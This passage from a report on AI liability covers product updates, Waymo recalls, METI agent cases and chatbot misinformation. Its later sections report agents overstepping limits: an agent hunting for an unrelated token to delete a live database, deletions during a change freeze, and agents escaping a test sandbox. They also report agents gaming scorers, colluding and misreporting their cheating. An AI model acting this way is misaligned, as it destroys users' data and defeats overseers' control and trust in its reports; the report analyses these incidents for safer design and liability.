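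Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a court normally considers how safe a product was when it went on sale, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the court considers how safe it was when that control ended. Control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through another company. While it has control, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied. The worker in case (b) could therefore bring an ordinary product liability claim. Chambers and Partners report that Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied the Directive's implications for Japanese law, including this question of timing.

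A&O Shearman points out that the English position could discourage developers from sending updates, since sending them may create a duty that did not exist before. But the firm argues that withholding an update is riskier. A court may find that the developer owed a duty anyway and breached it by doing nothing, and the uncorrected fault makes an injury and a resulting claim more likely.

Suppose a fault injures ten people a year, and an update would prevent nine of those injuries but cause one new one. A developer liable only for harm caused by its updates would pay for one injury if it released the update and none if it did not. If it were also liable for harm caused by a missing update, it would pay for two injuries if it released the update and ten if it did not. The European rule creates the second set of incentives. The English reply works when the developer probably owes a duty anyway,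 as a robot's maker does to people near the robot. It is less convincing for volunteers who maintain free software, because they might owe nobody a duty if they stopped.

### Changes approved in advance

American regulation of medical devices offers a model for updating AI carefully. The maker of an approved device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A developer that wants to retrain its AI regularly could therefore have to apply for every new version. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

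A plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, the developer of an eye-screening AI might want to retrain it for a second type of camera. In its plan, the developer would state how many patients it will photograph with the new camera, reserve some of those patients' images for a final test, and promise to release the new version only if it detects at least 85% of cases. If the new version detects 83%, the developer cannot release it under the plan. The plan also could not cover teaching the AI to detect a different disease, because that would change the device's FDA-approved purpose.

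Setting the pass mark in advance removes the temptation to lower it once the results are in. The pass mark also has to be based on the original device's performance. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates can lower an AI's score from 87% to 82% without any of them failing its test.

These plans suit improvements that a developer can foresee, but they help little with unexpected faults. Most AI outside medicine has no regulator to approve a plan. Any developer can still write its own, and a court could compare that plan with what the developer did.

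### Testing, releasing and undoing an update

A developer should keep every failure it learns about as a permanent test and run each new version on all of them. It should compare individual cases as well as the total. Suppose a robot's old software gets 50 of 1,000 difficult cases wrong and the new version gets 40 wrong. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 in cases the old version got right. If some of those 20 involve people in the robot's path, the developer should not release the update, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

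The next step is to release the update to a few machines. Suppose a faulty update makes delivery robots cross wrongly once in every 1,000 crossings, and the developer needs two days after the first error to understand it and stop the release. If the whole fleet of 250 robots had the update, they would make 10,000 crossings in that time, and about ten more would go wrong. If only ten robots had it, they would make 400 crossings, and there would probably be no further error.

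A small first stage has to last long enough to reveal faults. By the rule of three, ten robots would need 15 days to make the 3,000 crossings that give a 95% chance of seeing this fault at least once. Staging also leaves the old software on the remaining machines, which is a problem if the update corrects something dangerous. The developer may then need to restrict those machines until they are updated.

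Finally, the developer should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, check that reinstalling it works, and decide before releasing the update which results will trigger a return to the old version. Going back restores any faults that the update had corrected, so the developer has to know which version is more dangerous.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has faced something close to case (b), though nobody was hurt. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road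 users would do. After that, the software in some cars calculated that they were in the bus's way, and they moved.

On 22 September, within about a week of the wide release, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of a car moving when it should have stayed still for a school bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for the next regular update, and it installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, the cars no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying still for a school bus. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, after all of them had received the new software. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

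The monitoring worked well, but the testing before release is harder to defend. A stopped school bus is an obvious scenario for a permanent test, and a simulated bus that kept its arm out for a minute might have exposed the fault. Since the behaviour appeared only with the August release, going back to the previous version would presumably have removed it too. Waymo might have had good reasons to keep the August release, for example if it had made the cars safer in other ways, but a court would want to hear them.

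The Austin school district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. The district twice asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused", a district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025). By late January the district had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026).

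At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction addressed a mistaken priority in the car's software and could not have prevented a person's mistaken answer. To find out whether it has solved a problem, a developer should therefore count all the dangerous events, whatever their cause.

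Five human drivers also passed that bus, which gives some support to Waymo's claim that its cars now handle school buses better than people do. But the benchmark is a careful human driver, who would have waited.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That does not prove the correction failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and even a much lower rate of violations could produce a larger number over the following year. Judging the correction requires comparing the number of violations per stopped bus the cars met before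 and after it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the car and reporting it.

### Withdrawal when no correction is ready

A developer that knows of a serious danger and cannot yet correct it may have to withdraw the AI from the conditions that cause the danger. Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to decide when to return an AI to those conditions. The company first stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were entering construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It reported more than a dozen such cases to the federal regulator in June and resumed the rides later in the year. Its cars then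 entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California restricted the service two days later, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of the month. No correction is available, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo issued a second recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. It had already corrected that fault with software.

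Nobody was injured in the closed-lane incidents, but Waymo returned to freeways before it had solved the problem. California will now require proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure to show that its cars fail at fewer than one in 1,000. It is still testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, which lets it collect this evidence without relying on the AI to protect road workers.

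Withdrawal also has drawbacks, so a developer should keep it as narrow as the danger allows, as Waymo did when it withdrew only from freeways. Suspending rides near Austin's schools for a few hours a day would have been similarly narrow, so Waymo's refusal was harder to justify once the violations continued after the correction.

### A model replaced underneath a service

Waymo writes its own updates. Many other companies rent a model from a supplier and run it over the internet, so the supplier can replace the model without the company changing anything. Suppose the manufacturer of METI's warehouse robot rents a language model to give workers advice on faults. For an overheating battery, the advice was always to call a technician. Overnight, the supplier replaces the model the manufacturer tested with a newer one it hasn't tested. The newer model scores better on general tests, but its advice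 is sometimes to switch off the alarm.

METI thinks the diagnostic AI can count as part of the robot even if it runs on a distant server. But the broader view in case (b) rests partly on the manufacturer issuing the updates itself, and here it does not. A Japanese court would have to decide whether choosing a model that its supplier can change is equivalent to issuing the updates. The European Directive also treats a manufacturer as having control over changes that another company makes with its authorisation or consent. That rule would probably cover a manufacturer that accepted automatic replacement in its contract.

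In negligence, the manufacturer would have a poor defence if it argued that the supplier chose the change, because it could foresee that the supplier would eventually replace the model. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. A careful manufacturer would use one, run its permanent tests on the new model before switching, and ask for enough notice to do so. If the supplier offered no fixed version, the manufacturer could send the model the same hundred questions every morning and turn off the advice if the answers became dangerous.

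These measures cannot keep an old model available forever. When the supplier retires it, the manufacturer has to accept the new one, find another supplier or withdraw the feature. The manufacturer may also be unable to pass on the cost of an accident to the supplier. A&O Shearman describes companies in this position as a "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to their customers for harm that their contract with the supplier does not cover.

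## AI agents and services built on another company's model

The warehouse AI only advises workers on faults. It would be an AI agent if the manufacturer also let it read the robot's sensors, order spare parts and switch off alarms. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using outside information and tools. According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business similarly define an agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". The guidelines' examples include agents that book trips and agents that help with customer support.

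An agent can make an error at any step of a task. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of completing a 50-step task correctly, so it fails about two tasks in five. To complete nine in ten, it would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step. If it still made errors at 1% of steps but noticed and repaired half of them in time, it would complete about 78% of tasks.

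One error often leads to others. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account may then refund the wrong card and write to the wrong person, even though it carries out both steps correctly. This can happen in seconds, so someone who reads only the agent's final report learns of the mistake too late to stop it.

### The course that did not qualify

In METI's case 7, a company that sells online courses answers customers with an agent that can search the company's manuals, its product information and the internet. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public tuition subsidy. The company's records list the course as ineligible, but the agent finds information online suggesting that the subsidy is widely available. It tells the customer that the course qualifies and recommends buying it. The customer enrols and later learns that there is no subsidy for it.

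METI is unusually tentative about this case and labels its analysis a supplementary discussion. It thinks it is too early to set out each party's liability in detail, because experts are still working out how to assess and manage the risks of agents. Much also depends on the technology and how a business uses it. METI lists the questions a court would probably ask, without predicting who would win, and expects the AI Guidelines for Business to add more detail later.

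METI thinks that much shorter waits and better answers at night can justify leaving some decisions to the agent. Accuracy is a harder condition to meet. Japanese law readily expects extra care from a business that describes its products to consumers, especially on points that affect their important interests. A subsidy is such a point because it can decide whether someone buys. The whole process therefore has to do at least as well as a reasonable employee, who would have found the answer in the company's own records. METI asks whether the developer designed the agent to answer the subsidy question accurately and, if so, what unusual sequence of events led to the wrong answer.

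Several design choices would have prevented it. The developer could have ranked the agent's sources so that the public body's official list came first, the seller's records came second, and general web pages could never determine the answer. Since the seller's records may be out of date, any conflict between them and the official list should go to an employee. It would be safer still to have ordinary software copy the word "ineligible" from the record into the answer, so that the model plays no part in determining eligibility. Ranking also protects against people who publish web pages specifically to mislead agents.

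The seller could also have sent all subsidy questions to staff. Suppose it gets 10,000 questions a month, of which 200 concern subsidies, and each of those takes an employee five minutes. At $30 an hour, the staff time would cost about $500 a month. If the agent would have answered 3% of the subsidy questions wrong, and each mistake would have cost a customer $500, the staff would prevent up to $3,000 of harm a month. At night the agent could promise an answer in the morning, which would delay only customers with subsidy questions.

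Finally, someone should have tested how the AI answers this question. A seller with 200 courses knows the right answer for each, so asking about every course in five ways gives 1,000 test questions that a computer can mark. The testers can also put misleading web pages among the search results. Few tests of an AI take so little work, so a developer that skipped this one would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

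METI would ask whether the developer had made the agent handle outside information and tools properly and had explained to the seller where people should stay involved. The seller would have to show that it had set up and run the whole process properly, for example by reporting wrong answers so that someone could correct their cause. If the agent was not accurate enough to answer alone, METI would treat it as assistive, and the seller might be liable for having too few staff to check its answers.

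### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

A Canadian tribunal decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel.

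The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It also rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind other courts. It offers little guidance on design because the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

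An English court would probably reach the same result. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. The developer of the model or the application is unlikely to count as the maker of the statement. Freshfields adds that the carelessness may lie more in people's decisions about how to design, test and deploy the system than in its output.

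Developers of general chatbots have done better in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. It also found that the host had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The Hangzhou court was similarly lenient about a general chatbot's false statement about a university campus.

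The difference makes sense because an airline knows its own fares and can test its chatbot on them, whereas OpenAI cannot check in advance what its model will output about every person.

METI and the Taskforce both give weight to telling customers that an AI wrote the answer and that it may be wrong. This label should count for little in case 7, because the customer still cannot tell which answers are wrong. A customer who could reach only the agent at night also had no easy way to check. A message saying that staff must confirm the subsidy before the customer pays would be much more useful.

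### Agents that deleted live data

The seller in case 7 can remedy the harm by paying the customer, but an agent that can change a company's data can cause damage that is harder to undo.

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. Car-rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and caused an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

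According to an account on bubbles.town, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It chose to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

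Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, considered Railway's failures worse than those of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, because they affected every Railway customer with live data. Some critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He has a point, since few customers would expect a token for web domains to let an agent delete a database, but PocketOS did leave the token where the agent could read it.

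Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The change is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because Railway already had one and only needed to apply it more widely.

Nine months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze intended to prevent any changes to live systems, but the freeze did not block the agent's commands.

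Instructing an agent to ask before acting is a weak safeguard. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her emails. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports her explanation that her real inbox was much larger than the dummy inbox she had tested, and that the agent lost the original instruction. If the email software had required her approval for deletions, it would have blocked them even if the agent had lost the instruction.

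### Design measures for agents that act

The PocketOS accident shows what the usual measures can achieve.

| Measure | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The token would have worked only for web domains |
| Limits on deletion | Railway's system would have refused to delete a whole volume |
| Reversible actions | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours |
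| Confirmation of grave steps | An employee would have seen a request to delete live data |
| Separate backups | PocketOS could have restored its data much sooner |
| Logs | Staff could have traced the steps, but only afterwards |

IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) recommends similar measures and advises companies to treat an agent like a privileged employee account. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* recommends giving each agent its own account, with the fewest permissions it needs and a live record of its actions. If agents share an account with staff, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what.

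Confirmation has to come from a person through a channel that the agent cannot use, because an agent that can send a delete command can often send the confirmation as well. The agent should also ask for confirmation only before the few steps that could do lasting harm, since an employee who gets 300 requests a day will soon approve them by habit.

Spending limits should cover totals as well as single payments. An agent with a limit of $200 per purchase can still spend $100,000 in an hour by making 500 purchases. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit the company's loss to that amount each day. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, but the software can hold the email for ten minutes so someone can cancel it.

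Restricting an agent makes it less useful. For example, a coding agent without access to live systems cannot repair them if they fail overnight. A developer could reasonably let the agent restart a failed server, since an unnecessary restart does little harm, but prevent it from deleting data.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this.

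The test has 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. The last column below shows the chance of cheating at least once in 20 such tasks, if the tasks are independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
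| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in score mean little. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find misbehaviour, so agents may cheat less often in everyday work.

Even the best rate is high for unreviewed use. A business that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 such tasks a day would expect it to cheat on eight of them. If one in a hundred instances of cheating did serious damage, that would happen about once every two weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra and about six times a day with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low score is therefore a reason to choose a model, but the business would still need permissions and limits.

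Most misbehaviour that users report does little harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. It rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about serious incidents, so the true share of severe incidents may be lower.

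An agent's own account is a poor check on its work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute found that models often failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and that fewer than half described the cheating as wrong when a user challenged them. A developer should therefore check an agent's work against logs that the agent cannot edit.

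Cheating can spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The habit carried over to a new problem, with 70% cheating again among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

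These results undermine the table's assumption of independence. One bad example in a shared record can affect a whole team of agents at once, so a developer should remove rejected work from the record as well as label it. For the same reason, it is riskier to rely on agents from the same team to check each other.

OpenAI lost control of AI agents during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to Faisal, each of about 1,200 agents should have worked alone, but together they sent one another over 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can harm outsiders before it releases anything, so its duty of care has to cover its own testing.

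### Dividing the duty between three companies

In Case 7, one company both developed and supplied the agent. In many real services, that company would rent its model from another. METI's study group did not discuss this arrangement, but a reasonable starting point is to expect each company to take the precautions within its control.

| Company | What it controls | What it could do in the subsidy case |
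|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training | Train the model to follow a stated order of sources, and publish how often it fails to |
| Service builder | The agent's sources, tools and permissions | Rank the sources, send conflicts to staff and test subsidy questions |
| Business user | Its records, its staff and the agent's tasks | Keep its records correct, answer the questions sent to staff and report errors |

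The UK Taskforce distinguishes narrow applications from general-purpose models. A&O Shearman explains that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable.

The argument that a developer cannot foresee how other companies will use its model is sound for unusual uses but weak for common ones, such as writing code and answering customers. These are among the most obvious uses of a language model, and a developer that advertises its model for them can hardly call them unforeseeable.

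Some business users remain responsible however carefully they chose a supplier, because English law does not let them delegate certain duties. One such duty is an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Another prevents a hospital trust from avoiding responsibility by blaming the developer of its diagnostic AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the Taskforce added this point only in its final statement.

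The rule helps the patient, who can sue the hospital without first working out which company in the chain made the mistake. The hospital can then seek a contribution from the AI's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer was also liable to the patient for the same damage. If the fault lay in a general-purpose model whose developer owed the patient no duty, the hospital would have to rely on its contracts and might bear the whole loss.

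### Whether the model developer should bear more of the duty

Gray Swan's figures support asking more of model developers. One model cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%, so the second model's developer will struggle to argue that a lower rate wasn't feasible. According to CyberScoop, the UK institute's researchers found that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and attributed it to training methods. A service builder usually cannot control those methods.

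Correcting a model's harmful behavior can also cost less than guarding against it in every service built on the model. If 5,000 service builders each spend $10,000 guarding against the same behavior, they spend $50 million. A model developer that could remove the behavior through training for $5 million would save the builders most of that money, and would also protect the customers of builders that took no precautions.

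The victim may also be unable to recover compensation from anyone. A small service builder may lack the money to pay for a serious injury and the bargaining power to get better terms from its supplier. APIL, an association of British personal injury lawyers, warned of a "justice gap" if courts decide that what an AI learns for itself breaks the chain of causation back to its developers. The Taskforce rejects that result for foreseeable acts but accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

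American law may already allow some claims against a model's developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a claim could proceed against Google as the maker of a component of another company's chatbot. The claim alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the chatbot, so the ruling may not apply to a developer that only rents out a model.

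The PocketOS accident is the best argument against holding the model developer liable. A properly restricted token would have stopped the deletion whichever model the agent used. A model that rarely cheats but can delete live data may be more dangerous than one that cheats constantly but can only write drafts. The model developer does not choose which permissions the agent gets. If the developer had to pay for every accident, service builders would have less reason to restrict their agents. The developer might also refuse to supply hospitals, or charge harmless users more to cover the risk from dangerous ones.

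Model developers also differ in what they can do after release. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for dangerous patterns and change or withdraw the model, but it can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. Pinsent Masons reports that the Taskforce gives weight to this kind of control in cases of deliberate misuse, where a developer may be liable if it could and should have prevented the misuse. Such control seems relevant to accidents too.

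It therefore seems best to hold the model developer responsible for tendencies the model shows across many services, and the other companies responsible for the set-up around it. The developer of a coding model can foresee that services will let the model run commands, and can test whether it searches for credentials it was not given, but cannot foresee that one customer has left a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. For the PocketOS deletion, a court would then ask what Anthropic's tests had shown about such searches, why Cursor could run a destructive command without approval, why Railway accepted the token, and why PocketOS had left it within the agent's reach.

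## Proving a careless design, and paying for harm that care does not prevent

The bus passengers in Tallinn know that a robot drove onto the crossing on red, but not whether Starship ever tested its signal reader beside a lit advertisement. A negligence claim could depend on that. In Japan, as in most countries, the person who sues has to prove the case. METI expects this to be difficult with AI because the evidence is highly technical and the companies hold most of it.

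### Obtaining the developer's records

A Japanese court can order whoever holds a document to produce it, and production is the general rule. METI expects developers to rely mainly on the exception for technical and professional secrets. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, the judge weighs the damage disclosure would do to the holder against the nature of the case and the need for the document as evidence. A court should be more willing to order production of test results for metal behind buckles than of the AI's source code, because a competitor would learn little from the results and they might decide the case.

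If a party to the case disobeys the order, or destroys the document to keep it from the other side, the court may accept the other side's account of what the document contained. If the victim could hardly prove the point without the document, the court may accept the point itself, for example that the manufacturer never tested the brakes with a full load.

A company outside the lawsuit faces only a fine for withholding records. If a service runs on a rented model, the decisive records may belong to the model's supplier, which may prefer paying the fine to disclosing them. The victim could also sue the supplier, but would need some basis for a claim against it.

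METI's study group also feared that companies might often pay victims to avoid disclosing evidence, which would keep engineers elsewhere from learning what had gone wrong. The group therefore wanted lawmakers to coordinate lawsuits with the information regulators collect. Waymo's school-bus fault shows the value of this, since the company explained it in a public filing with the American regulator, without any lawsuit.

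### Three ways of presuming negligence

Japanese courts have sometimes presumed negligence when a victim could not prove it directly. METI describes three patterns, mostly from medical and environmental cases.

In 1996 the Supreme Court held that when a doctor ignores the precautions in a drug's package insert and an accident follows, a court presumes the doctor was negligent unless there was a good reason to depart from the instructions. A developer that skips a test required by its own release procedure is in a similar position if the test would have revealed the fault that caused the accident.

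In 1957 and 1964 the court dealt with injections that had become infected. The victims could not show whether the fault lay in the solution, the needle or the doctor's hands, but each possibility involved carelessness, so the court did not have to choose. This reasoning does not work well for AI. Even a careful developer's AI will occasionally miss a blade, so one possible explanation for a miss is that nobody was careless.

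The third pattern comes from a 1994 case about a tidal barrage on the Nagara River. The Gifu District Court ruled that the defendant had to show first, on adequate grounds, that the barrage was safe, partly because the defendant had the safety documents. AI developers also have the safety documents for their systems. But the claimants wanted to stop construction, so the court was judging a plan. After a single accident, a developer with a known error rate could never prove that its AI was free of danger. It would be fairer to make the developer show that it had looked for the danger and dealt with it reasonably.

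METI warns that these presumptions are exceptional and that courts cannot apply them unchanged to AI. It thinks a court might consider a presumption when life or health is at stake, when the developer broke a specific duty, or when the uncertainty is very high.

### Malfunctions in a machine whose behaviour varies

Product liability claims can be easier to prove. Japanese courts have presumed a defect when the victim proved that someone was using the product in the ordinary way and that an abnormal event caused the harm.

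Ordinary use of an autonomous machine is fairly easy to establish. METI suggests checking whether the owner roughly followed the manufacturer's specified conditions and methods. Abnormal behavior is harder to identify. A robot that suddenly lunges for no reason is obviously behaving abnormally, but a learned system behaves differently in different surroundings. If several features of the site might have contributed to a dangerous movement, METI thinks a court may require the victim to prove that the robot departed from its intended design.

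That requirement could defeat the strongest claims. According to Starship, the Tallinn robot misread the signal, and its designers intended it to drive off at a green signal. A victim who had to show a departure from the design would need to examine the inner workings of the signal reader, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary. It would be better to compare the robot's behaviour with what people may reasonably expect of it. A delivery robot that enters traffic on red is behaving abnormally by that standard, whatever happened inside its software.

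### The European rules on disclosure and presumption

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), updates common rules from 1985. It covers AI and other software, whether or not it is built into a machine. According to the law firm Covington (2025), victims can also claim for psychological harm, property damage of any amount, and lost or corrupted data.

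According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for a customer's purely financial losses. The customer in METI's subsidy case would therefore have to recover the tuition fees under some other law.

A victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence that is necessary and proportionate. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a judge can also make the company present the evidence in an understandable form. This is particularly useful with AI, because most victims could not make sense of a million lines of raw log entries. If the company withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, whereas a Japanese judge can choose whether to do so.

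The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm if it typically causes harm of that kind.

A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The victim then need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to Chambers, someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain precisely how the system works. The company can still rebut the presumption, but Freshfields sees a considerable risk that judges will find a case too complex and skip evidence they should have heard.

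Even so, the victim needs some evidence that the AI was below standard. A consumer cut by a blade that the AI missed cannot show this from the miss alone, because even a good inspection AI misses a few. If the developer's disclosed tests showed that the AI missed half of all blades behind buckles, the AI would probably be defective.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November but had no government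 bill in parliament on 4 December. A directive does not by itself create claims against private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on its old law.

The new national laws will also differ. Denmark's draft lets a court order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's lets the court decide only how the company presents existing evidence. Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits this.

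The Tallinn passengers cannot use any of these rules, because the robot was already on the road in October, too early for the Directive to cover it.

### Taking a malfunction to an American jury

In an American negligence case, the judge can end the claim before a jury hears it if the victim has no evidence that the developer was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for serious malfunctions, modelled on one in American product liability. It would apply when an AI model does something closely resembling a crime or intentional wrong by a person, or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The jury could then hear the case without further evidence of carelessness, but could still decide for the developer.

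A malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if it is much more common in carelessly built systems than in careful ones. Suppose one developer in ten is careless. If careless developers' inspection AIs miss 10% of blades and careful developers' miss 2%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer whose AI missed a blade was careless:

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 36%.

Now suppose that careless developers' agents break into another company's computers once in 100 tasks, and careful developers' agents do so once in 10,000. After one break-in, the probability that the developer was careless is about 92%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to send the break-in case to a jury but ask for more evidence in the blade case.

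The proposal would also give developers a reason to keep good records, because a developer that never looked for a danger would have little to show the jury. This partly addresses Ramakrishnan's own worry that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. But a developer that discovers a danger before anyone gets hurt still creates evidence against itself, and if it says nothing, there may never be a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that government or neutral experts must check developers' safety work in advance.

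### Causes that appear only in statistics

Proof of a careless design is not enough if the accident might have happened anyway. METI gives a hypothetical example in which an inspection firm should have used an AI that detects 90% of foreign objects, but used one that detects 70%. The AI misses an object and someone gets hurt, but the better AI might have missed it too.

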